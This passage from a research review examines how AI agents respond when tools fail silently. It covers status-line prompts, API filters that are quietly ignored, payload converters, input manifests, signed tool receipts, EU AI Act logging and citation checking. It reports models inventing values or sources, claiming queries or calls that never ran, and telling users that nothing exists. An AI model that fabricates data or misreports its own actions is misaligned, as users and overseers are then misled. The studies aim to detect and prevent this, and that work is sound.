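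### A required line for the model to fill in

Sethi and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". It was told to choose FAILED whenever the tool gave no usable value, such as when it returned an error message, an empty result, a redacted field or garbled text. The rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% (97 answers) to 0.87% (6 answers). Ninety-two answers improved and one got worse.

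Two weaker instructions reduced the rate less. Replacing the sentence about the tool's value with a request to verify the result lowered the rate to 4.51%, and keeping that sentence while adding a request to verify lowered it to 6.54%. The researchers think these instructions were less effective because they request a check without specifying what the model should write if the check fails. They also audited the standard prompts of nine frameworks, the toolkits that developers use to build agents, and found that none specified what to do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result.

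Adding the status line to three of those prompts, with no other change, reduced dishonesty in each.

| Framework | Before | With the status line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (eight systems kept back for testing) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

These reductions are worthwhile, though smaller than the one with the researchers' own prompt. A company's software can also check the line automatically. When the model wrote FAILED, the answer underneath was an honest report more than 99% of the time. The model fabricated nearly half the time when it left the line out, so a missing line is also a good reason to hold back the answer. But some answers gave a false explanation after a correct FAILED, so a program can use the flag to block an answer but shouldn't assume that the explanation is true.

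This remedy is not a clear example of a tool declaring its own failure, because the tool still returned "ok" and the model wrote FAILED. The result arguably also supports the view that the model should notice what is missing, since gemini-2.5-flash could recognise nearly all of these payloads as useless once the prompt gave it a way to report this. For visibly broken replies, adding a sentence to the prompt may achieve much of what a better tool would.

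However, every reply in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would get a perfect score. The 0.87% therefore doesn't measure how often the line makes a model reject good data. Such rejections can be frequent, as with the vision model that declined about one correct image in seven after training.

The tools were simulations that always failed, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real tools fail. Most of the conditions used a single model. Three others, gemini-2.5-flash-lite and two open models from OpenAI, were tested on a shorter version, and all three fabricated more when the prompt told them to rely on the tool's value. The answers were labelled by gemini-2.5-pro, which is from the same family as the main model, and AI judges tend to favour answers that resemble their own. One person checked a sample of 30 labels and agreed with the judge on 94.4% of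 the sampled items that the main results cover.

### Agents and wrong values that look right

Kraishan compared declared errors with values that, unlike a redacted balance, have nothing visibly wrong with them, in longer tasks such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. Six models, two each from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, worked through 24 tasks from a public benchmark, for 1,920 trials in total. In each pair, one model reasons at length before acting and the other doesn't.

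In most trials, the software broke one tool call partway through the task and let later calls behave normally. Three of the faults came with an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a renamed parameter. The fourth changed the returned value but kept its type and shape. Another model then judged from what the agent wrote next whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, without being told which trials contained a fault.

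| What happened | Agent reported a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8% |
| No fault, and the call succeeded | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the declared faults about equally often, even though these faults call for quite different responses. Without an error message, detection was about 32 points lower. Agents also often reported a problem when there wasn't one, as the last row shows. If 26.8% of agents would have complained anyway, then the fault itself produced a complaint in about 44% of the remaining trials with a wrong value ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)) and about 88% of those with an error message. This adjustment assumes that false complaints are as common in trials with a fault as in trials without one, which may not be quite right, but it suggests that agents miss more than half of these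 wrong values.

Longer reasoning didn't help. Across the pairs, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. They changed their next action more often but recovered about equally often. Three pairs are too few to generalize about reasoning models, and in one pair the reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

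Kraishan also asked the Claude pair to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. The status line had succeeded, but it was for a different problem, since it specified what a model should write when it found obvious junk. A general request to check can't do much if the junk looks like a normal number, and these agents were also in the middle of a long task.

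Wrong values had little effect on whether agents left the simulated systems in the correct final state. If an agent only reads a wrong value, its actions stay the same but what it tells the user changes. For a user who asked for a report, what the agent says matters most.

### Filters that a service quietly ignores

Researchers planted the faults in those experiments. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether real services fail silently. They sent requests to commercial data companies' APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. Four calls to a people-search service show the problem. Each searched for people at vice-president level, and three also specified a company size of 51 to 200 employees.

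| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | left out | 160,884 |

The service's term for this level is "vp" and it writes ranges with a comma, so only the top call is correct, but all four returned a success status. An agent that wrote "vice_president" would get no results and conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. An agent that wrote the range with a hyphen would get 160,884 people, the same number as with no range, which shows that the service ignored the filter. At most 28,417 of them work at a company of the right size, so more than four in five of the results are wrong. A careful reader might question an empty result, but is less likely to question a long list of real vice presidents.

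Li and colleagues turned this comparison into a general test. For each parameter (a field in the request, such as company size), they sent a base request without it, then repeated that request once with a valid value and once with a plausible mistake, such as a synonym, a plural or a misplaced hyphen. They then compared the number of results and the first five rows.

- If the mistake gives the same results as the valid value, the service has interpreted it correctly.
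- If the mistake gives nothing and the valid value gives something, the service has presented a bad request as a search with no matches.
- If the mistake gives the same results as the base request, the service has discarded the filter.
- If the results match neither, the service has read the value as something else.

Comparing replies reveals a discarded filter, which no single reply could do. The researchers sent each base request twice because live data changes. In one case, the count dropped from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 between calls. They also set aside 42 of 135 parameters because even a valid value didn't change the results. Some services may have been ignoring every value they received for those parameters, so the test probably undercounts silent failures.

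They ran it on services from 27 companies and found that the best predictor of whether a service would report a mistake was how the company wrote its rules. An API usually comes with a *schema*, a description of its parameters that software can read. The schema can list the accepted values or set a numerical limit, or the documentation can explain the rule in prose. Leaving aside mistakes that the services interpreted correctly, the services reported all 111 mistakes where the schema contained a rule that software could check. Where the rule was only in prose, 44 of 61 mistakes failed silently.

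The 111 out of 111 result is not very surprising, because a program that has a list of legal values can reject a value that isn't on it. The requests all went through Monid, a service that gives customers access to many data companies through one account, and Monid's own software rejected 110 of the mistakes before they reached the data company concerned. The prose-only result is more informative because it shows what happens when only the data company's software can catch a mistake. Monid's error messages also named the faulty parameter and listed the values it accepts, so an agent could correct its request, whereas the data companies' messages indicated only that the input was invalid.

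Rules that software can check are also rare. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions had such a rule, and 40.1% of the descriptions included at least one rule in prose that was missing from the schema.

Li and colleagues disclose that they work for Monid, which sells a layer that sits in front of the data companies. The results suit Monid's business because the paper shows this layer catching mistakes that the data companies let through. They argue that the findings make the data companies look bad more than they make Monid look good. The team has released its code and an identifier for every call, so outsiders can check individual results.

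Researchers without that interest have found the same behaviour elsewhere. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tried plausible mistakes on 15 public research databases. Eleven of the databases failed silently at least once, and one returned a count 691 times too large.

### What users heard, and a fix in the schema

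Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding engineers at US companies, to see how such failures affect users. The search service accepts 18 terms for a person's department, but its description gives only one example, "executive". The models used a term outside the list in all 88 attempts. When a description listed all the accepted terms, models got them wrong only 9 times in 178.

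The researchers then found the accepted department terms by trial and error and listed them in the schema. Misses fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. This is better than an error message because the models chose a valid term from the start and had no failure to report.

Without the fix, 94 conversations ended with an empty result. The models tried another term in 11 of these (12%), and none of the new terms worked. The accepted term for information security staff was "it", but the models tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", which were sensible guesses. In 41% of the 94 conversations, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without hedging. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In another 12%, the model invented a figure, such as 120,000 people working in human resources. Most answers included some caution,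 but a user who reads that the search may have been too narrow has even less information than the agent about what went wrong.

### Turning silent failures into declared ones

These experiments support converting null, redacted, truncated and malformed payloads into declared errors before the model sees them. A small program between the tool and the model can do this by checking each reply against a specification, such as the required fields, their types and the expected number of rows. If a reply doesn't match, the program replaces it with an error describing the problem. In the hypothetical insurance claim, the empty exchange rate would become an error stating that the service returned no rate, and the model would have much less reason to supply one from memory.

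Sethi and colleagues propose this conversion as future work and haven't tested it. If their model treated converted failures like the signalled ones, its dishonest rate would fall from 14.1% to about zero. An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, and it suggests a smaller gain. They took 27 tasks and broke the same tool call in the same place each time, changing only what the tool returned.

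| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Declaring the failure cut fabrication by more than half. It also raised the share of correct answers, because the tasks had another route to the data, and an agent that knows one route has failed can look for the other. Fabrication fell from 25% to 0% in DeepSeek-V4, the strongest of the four models, but only from 37% to 33% in the small Llama-3.1-8B. The agents' tasks had several steps, which probably gave them more material for a false answer than a model has with a single bank-balance query. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking also sometimes gave deceptive answers when its browsing tools were broken.

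An instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value helped in the same cases as a declared error. When the system denied permission to read a file, the instruction reduced fabrication from 15% to 6%. It didn't help with partial data, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%, presumably because the models didn't classify their answers as made up.

The converter removes the bad value instead of adding a warning to it, and this difference matters a great deal. Dip and colleagues asked agents to count the catalogue records that matched several conditions, and made the catalogue return wrong counts with a success status. Their software could detect the wrong counts, and they used seven open models to compare several ways it might respond.

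| What the software did with a count it knew to be wrong | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Passed it on with a warning | 70.1% |
| Passed it on with a warning, and allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer | 18.2% |
| Withheld it, and accepted only counts that had passed the check | 1.7% |

The agents saw the warnings, and their stated confidence dropped. Many mentioned the problem in their answers, but they still gave the number. Letting them say that the count can't be determined helped a lot, much as the named FAILED state did for Sethi and colleagues, though the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% between models. Results for newer models were no more uniform. A warning alone cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly increased them for GPT-5.6 Luna. Withholding the value kept wrong answers to at most 4% for every model in the study.

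The drawback is that users often get no answer. When the catalogue was faulty, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, and agents mostly said they couldn't determine the count. When the catalogue worked, accuracy didn't change.

An error message can reduce that drawback by including what to try next. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached a notice to suspicious results that listed other tools able to do the same job. Across four models, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, the notice without the list of tools made no measurable difference. So a currency converter that returns the message "no exchange rate returned" is useful, but it would probably be more useful if the message also named a second rate service.

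### What conversion cannot catch

An empty result is sometimes correct. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave models an empty list from a simulated company system and counted "no transactions found" as a fabrication, since the system had failed. But a customer who has made no transactions gets the same empty list, so a converter that turned every empty list into an error would be wrong about those customers. The tool itself has to distinguish the two cases, for instance by reporting that it found the account and that the account has zero transactions. The wording also matters, because a vague message about restricted access might encourage the invented privacy policies that Singh also observed.

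Automatic rules for spotting bad values have a similar problem. Panthi and Abdelfattah derived theirs from normal traffic. If a price had always been above zero, for example, the software would flag a negative one. On difficult tasks, this caught 79.6% of faulty results and wrongly flagged 1.39% of good ones. If 100 out of 10,000 results were faulty, the rules would flag about 80 of them, along with about 138 of the 9,900 good ones, so nearly two in three flagged results would be fine. That's tolerable if the software only adds a notice, but a converter would withhold more good data than bad. To avoid this, Dip and colleagues withhold a result only when it breaks a rule that must always hold, and give a warning when it breaks one that the software has learned.

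Rules also work better on numbers than on text. When Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their rules on faults modelled on real incidents, detection fell to about 46%. The rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 with corruption inside plausible text. A cached error page is a fault of the second kind, because it is text and the system expects text.

A number with the right type and a believable size will pass almost any check of the payload alone. Sometimes extra queries can expose it. If N is the count that a database returns, then

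N(human and liver) + N(human and not liver) = N(human)

must hold for a collection of tissue samples, whatever the true counts are. If the database ignores the tissue filter and holds 100 human samples, all three queries return 100, and 100 + 100 is not 100. This is the rule that Dip and colleagues used to catch the wrong counts, and it needs no knowledge of the right answer. But an error that is consistent with itself gets through. If a search for "cat" also counts everything labelled "cattle", the sums still add up. On six kinds of fault that the team wrote after finishing the software, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

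Some requests go wrong before the tool receives them. Li and colleagues asked models for certified pre-owned cars from a service whose description said "used or new". The service also accepted "cpo", but the description didn't mention it, and all 23 calls asked for used cars. The service correctly returned used cars, so it had no failure to declare. Putting the full list of accepted values in the schema fixed this too.

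In the insurance claim, a converter would easily handle the exchange rate. It could flag last year's policy only if someone had written a rule comparing the policy's dates with the date of the accident. It would let the surveyor's summary through, because a one-page summary is a complete and valid document. A search tool has the same difficulty if it always returns its closest matches, however poor they are. If the driver forgot to attach the photograph, no tool ran, so there is no reply that could contain an error. Catching that omission would require a list, kept outside the tools, of what the claim needed.

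## The view that software outside the model should record each access

On this view, ordinary software should keep a list of the inputs a task needs and mark each one when the system accesses it. The program that opens a file can record the access as it happens. A model asked afterwards whether it opened the file has only its context to rely on, and it generates the reply in the same way as the rest of its answer. Earlier Claude models, for example, sometimes wrote out database queries and results when no query had run. A log of the calls would have had no entry for those queries.

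A record also shows when an input was never accessed. In the insurance claim, the list has a row for the photograph from the start, and the row stays empty if the photograph never arrives. Because the software doesn't rely on the model's honesty, a developer who switches to a newer model doesn't have to check again that the log is accurate.

### Building the input manifest

Before the run, the software writes down R, the set of required inputs. During the run, it adds an input to a second set, A, once it has verified that the input's content reached the context. At the end, it reports R − A, the required inputs that are not in A. Writing down R first stops the model from quietly dropping an item it couldn't find.

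A plain yes or no for each input would hide where the input got lost, so the manifest keeps five separate states.

| State | Meaning | Software that can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The system asked for the input | The program that runs the agent |
| Delivered | The input's bytes arrived | The upload service or tool |
| Parsed | A program converted the bytes into text or an image that the model can process | The extractor |
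| Placed in context | The content went into the prompt | The program that assembles the prompt |
| Cited | The answer names the input as a source | A program that reads the finished answer |

The failures described earlier happen at different points in this table. The chat service that passed on only an attachment's title had the text but never placed it in the context. OpenAI's "auto" setting placed only about 72,000 of a long text's 136,958 tokens in the context, so the manifest should record how much of an input arrived as well as whether any of it did. An engineer who sees the last state an input reached knows which program to look at.

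The software should add an input to A only when all of its content is in the context. If it counted a file as accessed on delivery, it would have counted the chat service's attachment. Comparing A with the answer's citations is also useful, though citation isn't a condition for A. If the answer cites an input that never entered the context, the model can't have read it, and a program can detect this without judging whether the answer is right. For inputs that did enter the context, citations are weaker evidence of use, because a model can use a document without naming it or name one without using it.

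### Checking that an attachment arrived whole

"Delivered" and "parsed" need evidence. Suppose a surveyor sends an insurer a 62-page report as a PDF. Four checks can show whether the insurer's system has all of it.

The first is the byte count. If the surveyor's software sent 8.4 million bytes and the insurer's received 3 million, the upload stopped early.

The next check is the file type. Many formats begin with characteristic bytes, and a PDF normally begins with "%PDF". If report.pdf begins like a web page instead, the system has probably saved a login page or an error page under the report's name. This check might have kept the cached error page from becoming the basis for an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".

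The third check compares *hashes*. A hash is a short value that a program computes from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 256 bits long, and changing even one byte of the file produces a different hash. The surveyor's software computes the hash before sending the report, and the insurer's software computes it again when the report arrives.

The last check compares the number of pages parsed with the number in the file. Suppose the extractor gets text from the first 40 of 62 pages and then stops. The byte count, file type and hash are all correct because the file is intact. But if page 40 ends a chapter, the text the model receives gives little sign that 22 more pages should follow. The manifest should therefore record "40 of 62", which keeps the report out of A. Page counts also raise some false alarms, because blank pages yield no text, and neither do scanned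 pages unless the software can read text from images. Listing the missing page numbers lets a person check those pages quickly.

For practical purposes, a matching hash proves only that the bytes that arrived are the ones the sender hashed. It doesn't prove that the sender chose the right file, since last year's policy would also match its own hash. It also doesn't show that the extractor read the file correctly. In Li's budget example, the spreadsheet was undamaged, but the model received a million where the screen showed $1,000.

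If the insurer's own upload service computed the first hash when the file arrived, a later match shows only that the file hasn't changed since then, so a file that arrived damaged would still pass. A mismatch can also be misleading, because resaving a PDF may change its bytes without changing its text. The software can also hash the extracted text and compare the result with a hash of the text in the prompt. This would catch a passage lost between extraction and the prompt, but not an extraction error.

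### The manifest for the insurance claim

In the invented insurance claim, R has five members. Suppose the insurer has described each one exactly, giving the version number of the policy in force and the document number of the surveyor's full report. Suppose also that the draft answer names all five as its sources.

| Required input | Requested | Delivered | Parsed | Placed in context | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
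| Repair invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of the damage | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Policy now in force | Yes | No (last year's policy came) | No | No | Yes |
| Surveyor's full report | Yes | No (a summary came) | No | No | Yes |
| Exchange rate | Yes | No (the reply was empty) | No | No | Yes |

Only the invoice is in A, so R − A contains the other four. The software can also detect that the answer cites four inputs that never reached the context, which is a good reason to withhold the answer.

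The result depends heavily on how precisely the insurer wrote R. If the list said only "policy" and "surveyor's report", last year's policy and the one-page summary would get a "yes" in every column. R − A would then contain just the photograph and the exchange rate, and the manifest would miss half of the failures. (Setting the right limits on age and version is a problem of its own.)

The most obvious objection to the manifest is that someone must decide what is required. This isn't a serious difficulty for an insurer that handles thousands of similar claims, because a person who knows the work can write one list for each type of claim and correct it when it is wrong. The list needs conditions, though. If it always requires a police report, and the police attend only one accident in ten, most manifests will show a gap that doesn't matter and staff will learn to ignore them.

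The objection is much stronger for open-ended requests. No standing list would cover a question such as "Is this lower than the quote you gave me on Tuesday?" Software can add some inputs by rule, such as every file the user mentions by name. For the rest, a model would have to propose R, and a model that overlooks Tuesday's quote when it answers may also overlook it when it writes the list. Still, writing the list first is probably the easier task. The model hasn't yet seen which inputs failed, and a person or another program can inspect the list before the run starts. The experiments described below don't test this argument, because they measure how well software can record and verify access, and none starts from a list of required inputs.

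### Receipts for tool calls

A manifest can be trusted only if its entries are accurate. For tool calls, the software that runs each call can protect the entries by issuing a *receipt*, a signed record of what was asked and what came back. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system built around these receipts. Zero-knowledge proofs can show cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output, but they take minutes per query and don't show that the output is true. Receipts are used to check whether the answer agrees with what the tools returned.

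In this design the *runtime*, the program that carries out the agent's tool calls, makes the receipts. The model asks for a call, the runtime performs it, and the runtime then writes, signs and stores a receipt. The model gets the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the full receipt. Each receipt contains:

- a unique identifier and the name of the tool
- a hash of the request and a hash of the raw output
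- the number of results
- key facts taken from the output, such as a sender's name or a price
- the time of the call and how long it took
- a signature

The signature is an HMAC, a hash that the runtime computes from the record together with a secret key:

signature = HMAC(identifier, tool name, request hash, output hash, time; secret key)

Anyone who has the key can check a signature by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. Forging one without the key would require guessing a 256-bit number. The runtime never puts the key in the model's context, so the model can write something that looks like a receipt but can't produce a signature that passes the check.

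The runtime can catch an invented call without the signature, because it looks up the identifier that the model gave and a call that never ran has no stored receipt. The signature is more useful for detecting later edits to stored receipts, but the published formula leaves out the result count and the extracted facts. Basu states that changing the count would invalidate the signature, but someone could change three results to five and the signature would still match. Including both fields in the formula would fix this.

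The system then has to match the answer to the receipts. The model is prompted to tag each factual claim with its kind of evidence and the identifier of the receipt behind it. The kinds come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the ways people can know something. The checks are as follows, leaving out comparisons, which have their own category.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the software checks |
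|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | Alice sent three emails | The receipt is genuine, and its count and facts agree |
| Inference | Alice seems worried about the deadline | The receipt contains the emails behind the inference |
| Outside source | Reuters expects rates to rise | The agent fetched a page from Reuters |
| Absence | No emails match | The tool returned zero results |
| No evidence | An opinion or a fact from memory | Nothing, so the software flags the claim |

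Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error, with 200 for each of six error types.

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
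| A web source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

These rates average about 87%, but the paper's headline figure is 91%. The two figures should agree because the six groups are the same size, and the paper doesn't explain the difference, so the lower one is the safer guide. The system also flagged 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each reply. By comparison, asking the model twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the errors, flagged 12% of the correct answers, and took three to five seconds.

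These are good results, but errors that a researcher inserts one at a time into a clean answer may be easier to catch than the ones models make themselves. The system also relies on the model to supply the tags, which Claude models did about 92% of the time and open models about 85%. An answer without tags counts as having no evidence, even if it's entirely correct. The software can catch invented calls and wrong counts without the tags, but to catch an inference presented as a fact, it largely depends on the model labelling its own inferences accurately.

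A more basic objection is that a search can have a valid receipt and still return a useless result. The people-search service described earlier returned nothing for "vice_president" because it used the term "vp". A receipt for that search would have a valid signature and a count of zero. If the model then told the user that no such people exist, the claim would pass the check for absence. Basu acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against wrong tool output.

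So receipts can catch a model that departs from what its tools returned, but not one that repeats a bad result. In the insurance claim, they should catch the remembered exchange rate if the model presents it as the service's, because the receipt for that call contains no rate. To catch bad results, the software would need to run a payload check like the one described in the previous section before signing each receipt, so that the receipt can record a failure instead of a success.

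### Moving the recorder away from the agent

A secret key inside the runtime is out of the model's reach, but other code in the same program may be able to read it. A faulty plugin, or one that an attacker controls, could then sign false receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) therefore puts the recorder in a separate process between the agent and its tools. The recorder uses a public-key signature, where one key signs and a different key checks, so an auditor can verify receipts without being able to forge them. It also removes the signing key from the settings it passes to each tool.

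The recorder distinguishes four outcomes for each call: the call completed normally, the tool reported an error, the tool rejected the request before running it, or the tool crashed partway through. In a test with ten calls of each kind, it classified all 40 correctly and no key leaked. It also detected all 200 receipts that the test altered after signing. These tests show that the software does what its design requires, but not how often it would help in daily use. The recorder still counts a reply with a success status and an empty value as a normal completion, so the four outcomes don't separate silent failures from real successes.

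Maxwell also built a checker that compares the agent's reply with the receipts. A small language model finds sentences that claim a completed action, and the software then looks for a matching successful call. In 60 live runs, the checker caught 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 good ones. In an earlier test on 250 replies, it flagged about 10% of the good ones.

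Seven of the 13 false alarms came from sentences of the form "attempted X, but failed". These errors are worrying because an agent that admits a failure is doing what it should. Maxwell argues that a false alarm causes only one retry, whereas a missed fabrication can corrupt stored data. That's reasonable for the other six false alarms, which came from unfamiliar tool names. But if the checker flags an honest failure report as unsupported, the model may well replace it with something worse. The checker also looks only for claimed actions, such as saving a file, so an invented description of a photograph would probably pass.

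The recorder covers only the tools connected through it. If the agent can also run commands directly on the computer, it can read a file without leaving a receipt. A manifest built from these receipts would then list the file as missing even though the agent had read it. And if a tool falsely reports success, the recorder will still sign that report.

Both of these recorders belong to whoever operates the agent. That works for a company trying to catch its own system's mistakes, but less well in a dispute. An insurer that rejected a claim without opening the surveyor's report would have a reason to change its log afterwards. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes having the service that receives the call sign the receipt instead. The exchange-rate service would record hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and whether the call succeeded. It would encrypt this so that only the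 agent's owner could read it, sign it with its own key, and publish it in a public log designed to reveal any later change. The insurer's software couldn't forge such a receipt because it wouldn't have the service's key.

Most of this remains a proposal. Figuera measured only the overhead of the cryptography, on a laptop, with a mock log running in the same program. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Figuera didn't test sending receipts to a real public log or measure how many false claims the receipts would expose. The paper also sketches four extensions that nobody has built, including a second encryption key for a regulator and regular signals from chosen services. A missing signal would suggest that someone was suppressing receipts.

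Figuera acknowledges two weaknesses. An agent that calls no services produces no receipts, so the owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. A log can also return ten valid receipts and withhold ten others. A manifest would help with both problems, because R lists the services that should have been called and the owner can look for a receipt from each. It wouldn't help with the driver's photograph, because the photograph goes straight from her phone to the insurer and no independent service can sign for it.

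The larger problem is that services have no reason to sign anything. By Figuera's own assessment, none had adopted the protocol in 2026. Regulation might change that. The paper's main example is the logging duty in the European Union's AI Act.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires AI systems classed as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it.

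The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. *Record-keeping*, aai-institute's guide to the Act, also notes the lack of specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record. A missing document could well count as an event relevant to risk, but the article doesn't explicitly require a list of required inputs or separate states for delivery and parsing. It also doesn't mention signatures, so it doesn't by itself give an exchange-rate service a reason to issue receipts.

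The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometrics, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by its start date generally must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

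*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors miss many serious failures in work that people and AI systems share, such as confusion over who was supposed to check what. A manifest would fill only a small part of that gap, by showing whether the evidence was available to check.

### Connecting a sentence to a passage

A log can list every document that the system opened and every sentence that it wrote without showing which sentence rests on which document. Citations supply the link, but a citation and a log can both be genuine and still belong to different answers. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, tie them together. Take the sentence "The customer's share is €250". Their receipt would record:

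- where the sentence appears in the answer
- the exact passage in the policy, with its position, a quotation and a hash
- the version of the policy, and whether the system had permission to read it
- a hash of everything the agent did, in order, up to the answer

A further hash covers all of these together, so moving the receipt to another sentence, run or version of the policy changes the hash, and the check fails.

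To test this, the researchers took valid receipts and swapped one part at a time. The check caught 1,275 of 1,280 swaps and wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. When a receipt had been moved to a different claim, citations with a separate log caught 18% of cases. Giving the citation and the log a shared run number raised this to 23%, while the combined receipt, which links the claim to the passage, caught 99%. Creating a receipt, checking it and rechecking the stored copy took about 2 milliseconds in total.

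The guarantee covers entries only after the recorder has written them. Hu and colleagues assume that the recorder is honest and working. If it logs the wrong text, the hashes will preserve that text. They suggest that systems needing more protection could use signed sources of events, but they didn't test this.

A record this detailed is also a privacy risk. A receipt for a medical claim would contain a line from the patient's file. The researchers warn that logs can retain sensitive content and identifiers that someone could link to a person, and they recommend restricting access, storing as little as possible and limiting how long the data is kept. Basu's receipts pose a similar risk because the extracted facts can include names and prices. Figuera's receipts contain hashes instead of the content, and only the owner can decrypt the receipts, though anyone can see which service signed each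 one.

Replacing text with hashes doesn't always hide it. If a payload is a whole number of euros below 100,000, anyone who has the log can hash all 100,000 possibilities and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. But hashes alone make a poor record for settling disputes, because once the insurer deletes the policy, nobody can read the clause that the answer relied on. Deleting everything quickly may not be an option either, because according to Figuera, Article 26 of the AI Act obliges organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for six months.

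Even a perfect access record doesn't show whether the passage supports the sentence. Hu and colleagues had people label whether the passage supported the claim in 384 pairs, and then accepted every claim with a valid receipt. This let through about 94% of the unsupported claims. The researchers expected this and treat support as a separate test, because a receipt shows only where a claim came from. An answer could cite the right line in the right version of the right policy and still get the customer's share wrong.

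## The view that the finished answer should be checked against its sources

Comparing the answer with the policy would catch that mistake. On this view, a separate checker should open each source the finished answer cites and confirm that it supports the claim. The checker can be a person, a program or another model.

The best argument for this view is that people act on the answer. An insurer, for example, pays the amount the AI system recommends, whatever the logs contain. A checker with the right source can catch a wrong amount without knowing what caused the error.

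The checker also needs no help from whoever runs the system. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court in 2023 sanctioned lawyers who had filed cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented. The court had no access to ChatGPT's internal records, but anyone with a legal database could look for the cases. Journal editors and customers who receive a letter from their insurer also can't see the system's records but can check the sources.

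### Four checks in order of difficulty

Suppose the system in the invented insurance claim writes that the policy covers a rental car for up to 14 days while a Swiss garage repairs the customer's car, and cites a page on the insurer's website.

| Check | What the checker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Looks for a record of the page | Pass: the insurer published it |
| The link opens | Requests the address | Pass: the page loads |
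| The page is on the subject | Compares the topics | Pass: the page covers rental cars |
| The passage supports the claim | Compares the claim with the exact wording | Fail: the limit is 14 days for repairs at home and 7 for repairs abroad |

A customer who clicks the link and sees a heading about rental cars and the number 14 would probably be satisfied. Ordinary software can do the first two checks. The third requires some understanding of language, and the fourth requires a careful reading of the conditions attached to the number. Lawyers face the same problem when a brief cites a real case for a point the case doesn't establish.

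### Invented addresses and references

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the first two checks on about 23,000 web addresses that ten commercial systems had cited in answers to research questions. They requested each address and looked for those that failed in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed but gone offline. They counted the remaining failed addresses as invented.

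Between 5% and 18% of each system's addresses failed, and each system had invented between 3% and 13% of its addresses. Two of the ten systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with simpler web search. Google's agent accounts for this gap. It invented 13.3% of its 11,309 addresses, while OpenAI's invented 3.5% of its 4,121, below the average for the simpler models.

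An invented web address is one of the few things in an answer that are good evidence the system never read its source, because no system can read a page that never existed. The system may, however, have read a real page and garbled its address. For four of OpenAI's search models, none of the failed addresses had an archived copy, which suggests these models wrote some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. But the archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would also count as invented.

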